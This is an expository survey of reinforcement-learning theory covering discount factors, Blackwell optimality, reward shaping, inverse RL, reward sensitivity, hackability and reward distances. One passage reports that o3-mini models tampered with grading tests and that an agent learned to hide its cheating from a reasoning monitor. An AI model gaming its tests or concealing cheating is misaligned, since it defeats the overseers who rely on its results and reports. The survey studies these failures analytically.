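In the two-state example, "move from A, stay in B" is optimal because γ is 0.9. With a general discount factor, an agent that always stays in A collects 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that moves to B and stays there collects 2γ/(1 − γ). Moving is better exactly when γ is greater than ½. At γ = 0.4, staying is worth 1.67 and moving is worth 1.33. The optimal policy changes even though the rewards and transitions stay the same, so a reward function doesn't determine an optimal policy without a discount factor.

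The best policy can change more than once as γ rises. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed option that gives 6 after one step and −8 after two. The delayed option is worth 6γ − 8γ², so it is best when γ is between ¼ and ½, and the immediate reward is best when γ is below ¼ or above ½. A very impatient agent won't wait for the 6, a moderately patient one waits for it and gives little weight to the later loss, and a patient one counts the loss nearly in full. Longer sequences of delayed rewards give polynomials of higher degree, which can cross the value 1 at any chosen discount factors, so the optimal policy can switch back and forth between the two options any number of times.

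### Doing without a discount factor

One alternative is the total reward, the plain sum of all rewards. This works when every run ends, as in a board game. But in the two-state example, "always stay" and "move from A, stay in B" both have infinite totals, so the total can't rank them.

Even when undiscounted total cost is a usable criterion, adding a discount factor can change which policy is best. Suppose that waiting costs 1 per step, and that crossing costs 15 once and takes the agent to a place with no further costs. Without discounting, crossing is optimal because its total cost is 15, while waiting forever has an infinite cost. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever costs only 10, so the optimal policy never crosses. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) analyse when discounting makes an agent miss its goal in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. They argue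 that designers should specify the true cost, such as time or energy, and let the task end when the agent reaches the goal.

For tasks that never end, the usual alternative is the average reward, which is the expected total over T steps divided by T, in the limit as T grows. Starting from A, "always stay" has an average of 1 and "move from A, stay in B" has an average of 2. Rewards earned in a finite stretch of time don't affect the average, so an agent that stays in A for a million steps before moving also averages 2. The average can also jump when the policy changes only slightly, as Grand-Clément and Petrik point out. If the agent moves from A with probability ε at each step and always stays in B, the average is 2 for every positive ε but 1 when ε is zero.

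### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal from every state for all discount factors close enough to 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a linear system, and solving it by determinants gives V(s) as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from s is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, the ranking of these policies from each state stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal at one γ in that range is therefore optimal throughout it.

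A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal. If a second route from A to B gave a reward of 5 on the way, both routes would have an average reward of 2, but only the route with the extra reward would be Blackwell-optimal.

In practice, one would like to solve the discounted problem at a single γ and know that the answer is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this takes more care than earlier authors had assumed. Their example has another option, with a reward of 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. This option is worth exactly 1 at γ = ¾ and less at every other γ. Taking the 1 at once is optimal for every γ above ½, but an agent that solves the problem at ¾ could pick this option instead. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal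 policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is ¾ in this example.

They also proved an upper bound on this number for all finite MDPs with rational rewards and probabilities, using the fact that the roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients can't be too close together. The bound is very loose. In the two-state example, the true value is ½, but the bound guarantees only that a γ within about five billionths of 1 is enough.

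Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, do much better by comparing only policies that differ in one state, which is enough because a policy that no single departure improves is optimal. Suppose that there are n states, the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size, and the transition probabilities have a common denominator M. Then γ is high enough if

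(1 − γ)/γ < 1 / (4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle. For the two-state example n = 2, W = 2, M = 1 and C = 3, so any γ above 0.96 will do.

The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is unavoidable. In one example, restated with rewards instead of costs, the agent can do nothing for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of −1 to gamble. It wins if it has n − 1 successes in a row, each with probability 1/M, and then receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. With 21 states and M = 2, a gamble has about one chance in a million of winning, and gambling is best only if γ exceeds about 0.999999. Value iteration would need millions of sweeps at that discount factor. Linear programming still takes only polynomial time, because the number of digits in γ grows slowly. For environments without chance, there is still a wide gap between the best bound and the worst known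 example.

*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) bounds the discount factors needed for a series of criteria between average reward and Blackwell optimality.

### Plans that stay best

Instead of the geometric weights 1, γ, γ², …, models of human choice often use hyperbolic discounting, for example with weight 1/(1 + t) for a reward t steps away. With these weights, a reward of 10 now is worth more than a reward of 15 one step later, which counts for 7.5. If both rewards are five steps further off, the 10 counts for 10/6 = 1.67 and the 15 for 15/7 = 2.14, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Once the 10 is available immediately, the agent takes it, reversing its plan. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), people show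 reversals of this kind in experiments.

Discounting is time-consistent if the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. Geometric weights have this property. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 15 one step from now counts for 13.5, so it is preferred to a reward of 10 now. Delaying both rewards by five steps multiplies both values by 0.59, so the 15 is still preferred. More generally, today's return is the first reward plus γ times tomorrow's return, so the agent ranks the possible continuations the same way today and tomorrow.

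The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that weights that depend only on the delay must be geometric to be time-consistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends this result. The proof is short in discrete time. Let d(t) be the weight at delay t, with d(0) = 1. An agent is indifferent between a reward of d(1) now and a reward of 1 one step later. Consistency requires the same indifference when both rewards are k steps further away, so d(k)d(1) = d(k + 1) for every k. Hence d(k) = d(1)^k, which is geometric discounting with γ = d(1).

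Other weights can be consistent if they depend on the date instead of the delay. Suppose the agent always gives a reward at step 5 the weight 1/6 and one at step 6 the weight 1/7, even once step 5 has arrived. It then still waits for the 15. However, the agent must keep track of the date, because the best action in a state can depend on it.

When discounting is inconsistent, the rewards and weights alone don't define the optimal policy. The definition also depends on how the agent handles its changing preferences. An agent that makes a new plan at every step ends up taking the 10, while one that binds itself to its original plan gets the 15. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a sophisticated agent, which foresees its future preferences and looks for a plan that none of its later selves would want to abandon. In the example, five steps before the choice,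 such an agent would give up as much as 0.48 in reward to have the 10 removed as an option. Endless tasks add another difficulty, because the weights 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have an infinite sum, so the return can be infinite too.

Time consistency supports the geometric form but doesn't determine γ. It also wasn't the original reason for using that form. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), Paul Samuelson, who proposed geometric discounting in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, and economists adopted it because it was tractable.

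### Discounts that depend on the transition

A discount factor can also vary with what happens. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the constant γ with a function γ(s, a, s′) between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all the transitions before it:

G = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + …,

where γ₀ is the discount on the first transition, γ₁ that on the second, and so on. A transition with discount 0 ends an episode, since nothing after it counts, and the agent can simply carry on from a new starting state.

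Intermediate discounts are useful as well. In one of White's experiments, a taxi collects a passenger and delivers them. Every step carries a penalty, turns carry an extra penalty, and that extra penalty doubles once the passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi makes as few turns as possible on the way to the passenger but then has to turn more afterwards, and its total reward for the trip is −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the second half of the trip has enough weight to change the taxi's route to the passenger, and the total is −7.7.

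Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rational preferences may require discounts that vary. An agent walks for ever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can step down one level at a time but can't climb back. Someone assigns these utilities:

| Start | Behaviour | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stay for ever | 50 |
| Middle | Stay for ever | 0 |
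| Low | Stay for ever | 100 |
| High | Go down to low without delay | 70 |
| High | Stay one step, then go down without delay | 60 |
| Middle | Go down at once | 80 |
| Middle | Stay one step, then go down | 70 |

No Markov reward on these three states reproduces the table with a fixed γ. Delaying the descent from the high path by one step gives 60 = R(high, stay) + 70γ, and the same delay on the middle path gives 70 = R(middle, stay) + 80γ. The reward for staying is therefore 10 − 10γ larger on the middle path. Dividing by 1 − γ shows that staying on the middle path forever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path forever, whatever γ is, but in the table it is worth 50 less.

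The conflict matters even though an agent never chooses where it starts, because the same equations also give the wrong ranking for a choice it does face. By these equations, stepping down from the high path to the middle and staying there is worth 10 more than staying high. By Pitis's own numbers, that move is worth −2 and staying high is worth 50.

The values in the table are consistent if the discount can vary with the state and action. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for staying give 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 for staying forever and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for a delay of one step. Pitis derives this form, a reward plus a multiplier for each state and action, from seven axioms about rational preferences. The multiplier may exceed 1, provided that the expected weight on the distant future eventually shrinks toward zero. For example, it can be 1.2 for trying to stay on the high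 path if the agent slips to the middle half the time, because the chance of remaining on the high path shrinks faster than the weight grows.

Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ, some Markov reward gives the correct optimal policy and optimal values. In the cliff example, that policy is to go down without delay. The fixed discount fails only in ranking the other policies, which matters if the agent can't find or carry out the optimal one.

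### Goal, environment or algorithm?

Sometimes γ is a measurable property of the environment. If a run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, it is still going at step t with probability γᵗ, and the expected total reward equals the discounted return. If the rewards are money, γ can be 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the interest rate per step.

White instead treats both the discount and the reward as part of the task, separate from the transition probabilities. Two later results support this view. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derive a reward and a multiplier for each transition from preferences that don't depend on the past. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that an axiom on preferences fixes the discount for each transition. But Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications γ isn't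 part of the task, and engineers use it only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong objective for endless tasks when the agent can't represent every policy. This is usually the case with function approximation, which replaces a table of states with a formula that has limited parameters, such as a neural network. When the set of policies is restricted, usually none is best from every state, so none is optimal in the standard sense. The earlier agent that had to use the same action probabilities in A and B is an example.

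A weighted average of state values would rank the policies, but Naik and colleagues reject the starting distribution as the source of the weights, because an agent in an endless task may never see its starting states again. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time that the policy spends there. The weighted average then equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so γ has no effect on the ranking. For example, the coin-tossing policy from the two-state example spends half its time in each state and earns 0.75 per step on average, so its mean state value is 0.75/0.1 = 7.5. They conclude that one should maximise the average reward directly. They consider raising γ towards 1 a poor substitute, because the required γ depends on an environment that the agent doesn't know, and many learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

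The title of their paper is stronger than its argument supports. The start value J gives every policy a single number, so maximising J is an optimisation problem, with or without function approximation. Whether J gives too much weight to the early steps depends on what the designer wants. In White's formalism, the designer can specify this with an "interest" function, which sets how much each state matters.

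The average reward can also fail to single out a best policy. Suppose the agent that must move with the same probability p in A and B starts in A. For every positive p, it spends half its time in each state and averages 1.5(1 − p). This average approaches 1.5 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the agent never leaves A and averages 1, so no value of p is best. Naik and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. The discounted start value needs no such assumption here, because at γ = 0.9 it is highest at the p of about 8 per cent found earlier.

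## When do two rewards amount to the same goal, and how much does a small change matter?

Different rewards can make the same policies optimal. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With the environment and γ fixed, two rewards can give every policy the same values, rank all policies in the same order, or have the same optimal policies. Each of these conditions implies the next, but not the reverse.

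Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the ordering of policies is usually what matters in practice. In a complex environment, such as a robot's, a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that the algorithm might produce.

### Changes that preserve the values or the ordering

Requiring two rewards to give the same action values leaves the least room for them to differ. The action values of a single policy determine the average reward for every state and action, so the two rewards can differ only in how that average is split among the possible next states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls such a change S′-redistribution. For an action that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a reward of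 5 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 4 in either case, or to 0 for success and 20 for failure.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes the values of policies but not their ordering. Utility functions can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying by a negative constant reverses the ordering.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ on the states, called a potential, and replace R by

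R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this preserves the optimal policies. Take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5 in the two-state example. Staying in A still gives 1. Moving from A now gives 0 + 4.5 = 4.5, staying in B gives 2 + 4.5 − 5 = 1.5, and moving from B gives −5. The Bellman equations then have these solutions:

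| Policy | Original V(A), V(B) | Shaped V(A), V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10, 20 | 10, 15 |
| Move from A, stay in B | 18, 20 | 18, 15 |
| Stay in A, move from B | 10, 9 | 10, 4 |
| Always move | 0, 0 | 0, −5 |

Under every policy, V(A) is unchanged and V(B) is 5 lower, because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted by γ, subtracts it. After t steps only γᵗΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term tends to zero as t grows. Every return from a state s is therefore lower by Φ(s), whatever the agent does. The start value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so shaping preserves the whole ordering of policies.

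Adding a constant k to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the potential −k/(1 − γ) in every state. This equivalence fails in tasks that end, because a terminal state must keep the value 0 and so must have a potential of 0. An agent that receives an extra 1 for every step before the end has a new reason to delay it.

Designers use shaping to speed up learning, for example with a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to a goal. The ideal potential would be V\*, because an agent could then act optimally by looking only at the next reward. With Φ(A) = 18 and Φ(B) = 20, the optimal actions, moving from A and staying in B, both give a reward of 0, while staying in A gives −0.8 and moving from B gives −3.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that several learning algorithms make the same updates with shaping as they would if the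 designer instead added Φ to their initial action values.

Bonuses that don't come from a potential can change the goal. In a 1998 case, researchers rewarded an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle for making progress towards a target, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace such bugs to rewards that don't come from a potential. The two-state example has the same problem if the designer adds 4.5 for moving from A but forgets the deductions in B. Always moving is then worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81) = 23.7 from A, more than the 22.5 from moving once and staying in B.

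Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can lead to a worse policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a version for a single environment. Suppose adding a reward F preserves the optimal policies for every original reward. When the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. In each reachable state, all actions therefore have the same action value under F. If we call that value −Φ(s), the Bellman equation gives F(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which is potential shaping, apart from redistribution.

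If every state is reachable, combinations of scaling, shaping and redistribution are the only changes that preserve the whole ordering of policies, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states. Start values are the heights of a plane over the polytope of occupancy measures. Two planes that rank all the polytope's points alike must slope in the same direction, so one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Once one reward is scaled by that multiple, the difference between the two rewards gives every policy the same start value, so by the argument above that difference is shaping.

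In the two-state example, the plane has height 10 + 8x − 11y, where x and y are the discounted numbers of moves from A and from B. The ordering of policies depends only on the direction of the slope (8, −11). The averaged reward has four numbers, but the potential accounts for two degrees of freedom and the scale for one, so a single angle determines the ordering.

The rewards can change much more if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. If the reward for moving from B rises from 0 to 2.8, it is still best to move from A and stay in B. But always moving is now worth 13.3 from A instead of 0, which makes it better than always staying, which is worth 10.

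### Equivalent rewards in a new environment

The cancellation in shaping happens on every trajectory, whatever the transition probabilities, so two rewards that differ by shaping remain equivalent in a new environment, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out. They don't remain equivalent when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.4, staying in A is optimal under the original reward, but under the shaped reward calculated for γ = 0.9, moving to B is worth 5.5 and staying in A only 1.67.

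Redistributing reward among the possible next states is guaranteed to preserve the average reward only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Rewards of 73.3 for success and −273.3 for failure average 4 when the chance of success is 80 per cent, as do rewards of 5 and 0. At 50 per cent, the first pair averages −100 and the second 2.5. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a suitable redistribution in the old environment can produce any average reward in the new one. The redistribution can't be detected from action values or observed behaviour, so a reward learned from either isn't guaranteed to give the right average where those probabilities differ. The result applies only when rewards can vary with the next state.

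### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. Someone who knew the optimal action values would have little left to infer, because every table Q is the optimal action-value function of exactly one reward R(s, a):

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max over b of Q(s′, b)].

With this reward, Q satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution. For example, suppose someone makes up the values 3 for staying in A, 7 for moving from A, −3 for staying in B and −5 for moving from B. The corresponding rewards are −3.3, 9.7, −0.3 and −11.3.

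Knowing only which actions are optimal leaves much more open. Choose any function V on the states, and any penalty that is zero for the optimal actions and positive for all others. The reward

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − penalty(s, a)

then has V as its optimal value function and exactly the chosen actions as its optimal ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that all rewards with those optimal actions have this form. The penalty is the gap between V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a). In the original example it is 0.8 for staying in A and 3.8 for moving from B. A policy's shortfall from the optimum is the expected discounted sum of its penalties, so always staying in A falls short by 10 × 0.8 = 8. Raising the reward for moving from B to 2.8 reduced the penalty there from 3.8 to 1, which is why always moving did so much better while the optimal policy stayed the same.

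*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, it is the same for every action, so the policy is optimal exactly when each of its actions leads to the highest average value at the next step. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this in a few lines from the optimality equation. For the policy "move from A, stay in B", the condition is V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). A constant reward satisfies this with equality, and also satisfies the corresponding condition for every other policy. Someone who sees an agent follow one policy can therefore never rule out that the agent's reward is constant, which would make all policies equally good.

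Mistakes can make behaviour more informative about the reward. Suppose an agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), and the observer knows β. The agent picks worse actions less often, so the observer can infer how much worse one action is than another from how often the agent picks each. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that such a policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to fix the whole ordering of policies.

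The same is true of people who compare trajectories. Take three trajectories with returns 0, m and 1, where m is between 0 and 1. A judge who never errs always ranks them in that order, so the observer learns nothing more about m and can't tell whether the middle trajectory is better than an even gamble between the other two, which it is only if m exceeds ½. If the judge errs more often when two returns are close, the observer can infer m from how often the judge errs, but this requires unlimited data and the right model of the errors.

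### How far the effects of a small change can reach

For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward. V\* is the largest of the values of finitely many deterministic policies, so it is a convex, piecewise linear function of the reward. Suppose staying in A gives a reward of x instead of 1. From A, always staying has value 10x and moving once to B has value 18, so V\*(A) is 18 up to x = 1.8 and 10x after that. The slope of V\*(A) is the discounted number of times the optimal policy stays in A, which is 0 below x = 1.8 and 10 above it.

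If no reward changes by more than ε, no policy's value changes by more than ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), and neither does V\*. If an agent follows the policy that is optimal for an incorrect reward within ε of the true one, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value, because the incorrect reward may make this policy's value too high by up to ε/(1 − γ) and the truly best policy's value too low by up to the same amount.

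The example reaches this bound. Suppose the estimated rewards are 1.4 for staying in A, −0.4 for moving from A and 1.6 for staying in B, each wrong by 0.4. To an agent in A, always staying there and moving to B to stay both appear to be worth 14. An agent that breaks the tie by staying in A loses 8, which equals 2 × 0.4/0.1.

In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. Shaping with Φ(B) = 5 changes one reward by 5, so the bound allows a loss of up to 100, but the actual loss is zero. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) addresses this in one-step problems, where an agent sees a context and picks a single action. A term that depends only on the context can't affect the best choice, so the paper's bound uses only the errors that remain after correcting for such terms. In problems with many steps, shaping terms built from potentials likewise leave the optimal policy unchanged.

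The values change gradually with x, but the best policy can change abruptly. At x = 1.79 the best policy leaves A immediately, and at x = 1.81 it stays there for ever. Measured by the agent's own reward, the wrong choice makes little difference near this threshold, since staying in A for ever at x = 1.79 loses only 0.1. But if x is an estimate and the true reward for staying in A is 1, raising the estimate from 1.79 to 1.81 lowers the true value of the agent's policy from 18 to 10.

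Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version. If every state has a unique optimal action, both for the given reward and for all rewards close to it, the optimal policy depends continuously on the reward. In a finite MDP, a small enough change in the reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If several actions tie for optimal in a state, an arbitrarily small change can make any one of them the only optimal action there. To prove this, Xu raises the action value of the chosen action by ε and uses the formula above to recover the reward, which differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε.

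Ties are rare among all possible rewards, since almost any random change to the numbers breaks them. Xu argues that they are still common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. In that setting, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and many texts lead to the same correct answer, so a small additional reward can decide between them. Xu cites an experiment that penalized a model by 0.0003 for each token by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to keep to the length without becoming less accurate.

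An entropy bonus, like the one Cao and colleagues use, removes the jump. Xu proves that with a bonus of weight λ, changing the rewards by at most ε shifts at most ε/(2λ(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state from some actions to others. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1 this is 50ε, so the bound doesn't rule out a complete change in the agent's behaviour when rewards change by 0.02. A larger λ gives a stronger guarantee but also a more random policy, which collects less reward.

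Xu's evidence from language models is weaker than the theorems. The most direct experiment used a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and three reward models, for safety, human values and general tasks. Xu trained it twice, and the only change between runs was a slight modification to the safety reward model. The two resulting models scored clearly differently on a range of safety and values tests. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. But Xu trained only one model per condition and acknowledges that training noise makes results vary from run to run, so some of the difference may not be due to the reward.

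Other cases in the paper involve larger changes. When OpenAI trained o3-mini models on programming tasks with a grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests, the models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80 per cent. In a related experiment, developers penalised an agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent solved more tasks honestly, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it. The models learned bad behaviour because the graders gave it high reward, so explaining these results doesn't require a discontinuity.

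### When can improving a proxy never do harm?

A grader that checks only the tests is a proxy, a reward that stands in for the one the designer cares about. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy is safe whatever path the optimisation takes. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite ways. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy value never lowers the true value.

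Unhackable pairs of rewards are provably rare. On the set of all stationary policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they order the policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Each reward's value is linear in the occupancy measure, so its graph over the occupancy polytope is a plane. If neither plane is flat and they don't slope in the same direction, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. Such a move is possible from any policy that takes every action with positive probability, because these policies lie in the interior of the polytope, where there is room to move in any direction.

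Suppose a proxy in the example gives 1.5 for staying in A instead of the true 1. It has the same optimal policy as the true reward and even ranks all four deterministic policies correctly, with start values of 15, 18, 15 and 0 instead of 10, 18, 10 and 0. But an agent that always moves from A and moves from B with probability 1/6 never stays in A, so its value is 13.0 under both rewards. If it switches to always staying, its proxy value rises to 15 while its true value falls to 10.

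Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that the result still holds for policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's optimum, and for nearly deterministic policies. It holds because both sets contain a small region in which the policy can vary in every direction.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures, any reward has another that is unhackable with it but neither equivalent to it nor constant. In the proof, they gradually change the reward and stop when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. In the example, raising the reward for staying in A to 1.8 makes "always stay" tie with "move from A, stay in B" at 18, and the proxy reverses no pair among the four deterministic policies. An agent that maximises this proxy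 may still choose to always stay and get a true value of 10, because unhackability rules out a loss of true value only when the proxy value strictly increases.

Whether a simplified reward is safe can depend on the exact reward values. For example, a robot might choose which of three rooms to clean, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, because no single room is worth more than another. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic more than cleaning the other two rooms together. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts all rooms equally is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, more than cleaning the kitchen.

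Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", but they concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a reversal even if the true values barely differ or if no learning algorithm would ever find the policies involved. It also treats both kinds of mismatch alike, although complex behaviour with high true value and low proxy value is mostly harmless because optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired proxy, and proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable on that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the policy that someone would actually deploy.

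### Measuring the distance between rewards

Two rewards rarely order policies in exactly the same way, so it would help to know how far apart they are. Comparing their numbers directly doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, first remove the differences that don't affect the ordering. One of their methods picks any fixed policy, computes its values V under the reward, and replaces the reward by the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over next states. This eliminates shaping and redistribution. They then divide by the size of the result to eliminate the scale, and measure the distance between what is left. In the example, with "always stay" as the fixed policy, staying gets 0 in both states, moving from A gets 8 and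 moving from B gets −11. These last two numbers are the slopes of the plane found earlier. Dividing by √(8² + 11²) = 13.6 gives 0.59 and −0.81. With ordinary straight-line distance, the results can range from 0 to 2:

| Changed reward | Largest change in any reward | Distance from the original | True loss from its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with Φ(B) = 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Every reward doubled | 2 | 0 | 0 |
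| Staying in A gives 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Staying in A gives 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Every reward multiplied by −1 | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they have the same policy ordering, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, meaning the true value that an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. An older distance, EPIC, gives neither bound, but unlike STARC it doesn't require the transition probabilities.

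Developers who train a reward model often check its average error on a test set instead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this check shows accuracy only on data like the test set, and an agent that optimises the learned reward will move to other states and actions. Suppose staying in A makes up 1 per cent of the steps in the data, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1.81 for staying in A instead of 1. The average error is only 0.0081 per step, but the best policy under the learned reward is to stay in A for ever, which loses 8 of the possible 18.

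A small enough average error does guarantee a small loss if the data cover every state–action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is δ, then no single error exceeds δ/p, and the loss is at most 2δ/(p(1 − γ)). The required δ therefore depends on the rarest state–action pair in the data. With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the average error must be below 0.0005 to guarantee a loss of less than 1.

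## Which sets and rankings of policies can a reward single out?

A designer usually has some behaviour in mind and looks for a reward that produces it. If the behaviour is a single deterministic policy, a suitable reward always exists. It gives 0 for the action that the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. The policy then has a value of 0 from every state, and any policy that takes another action in a state it reaches has a negative value. In the example with states A and B, "always move" was the worst policy under the original reward. With 0 for moving and −1 for staying, it is the best, with a value of 0 from A. "Move from A, stay in B" is worth −9 from A, and both policies that stay in A are worth −10.

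A reward can single out some sets of policies. Suppose each state has a nonempty set of allowed actions, and the reward is 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others. The policies that are optimal from every state are then exactly those that use only allowed actions. Since optimal policies can mix optimal actions freely, Skalse and Abate conclude that no other set of stationary policies is the optimal set for any reward.

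Most sets fail this test when there are many states. With two states and two actions, each state has three possible sets of allowed actions, so 9 of the 15 nonempty sets of deterministic policies can be optimal sets. With ten states and two actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible optimal sets, but the number of nonempty sets of deterministic policies has 309 digits.

### Three kinds of task

A designer may care about more than which policies are optimal. In a grid world from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent has to reach a goal square and avoid a fire. The instruction to reach the goal quickly doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) therefore considers three kinds of task, one with two versions. The paper assumes a fixed starting state and considers only deterministic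 policies.

| Task | What the reward must achieve |
|---|---|
| Acceptable set, equal criterion | All acceptable policies have the same start value, and every other policy has a lower one |
| Acceptable set, range criterion | Every acceptable policy has a higher start value than every other policy |
| Partial order on policies | Start values agree with every comparison in the order |
| Partial order on trajectories | Returns over the first N steps agree with every comparison in the order |

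A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. An order on trajectories can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty.

### One action in each state

The main counterexample has only two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent starts in s₀, and both actions always take it to the other state. Policy 12 takes action 1 in s₀ and action 2 in s₁, and the other three policies are named the same way. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so 12 and 21 are acceptable and 11 and 22 are not.

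At γ = 0.9 every policy makes 5.26 discounted visits to s₀ and 4.74 to s₁. Therefore

J(12) = 5.26 R(s₀, 1) + 4.74 R(s₁, 2),
J(21) = 5.26 R(s₀, 2) + 4.74 R(s₁, 1).

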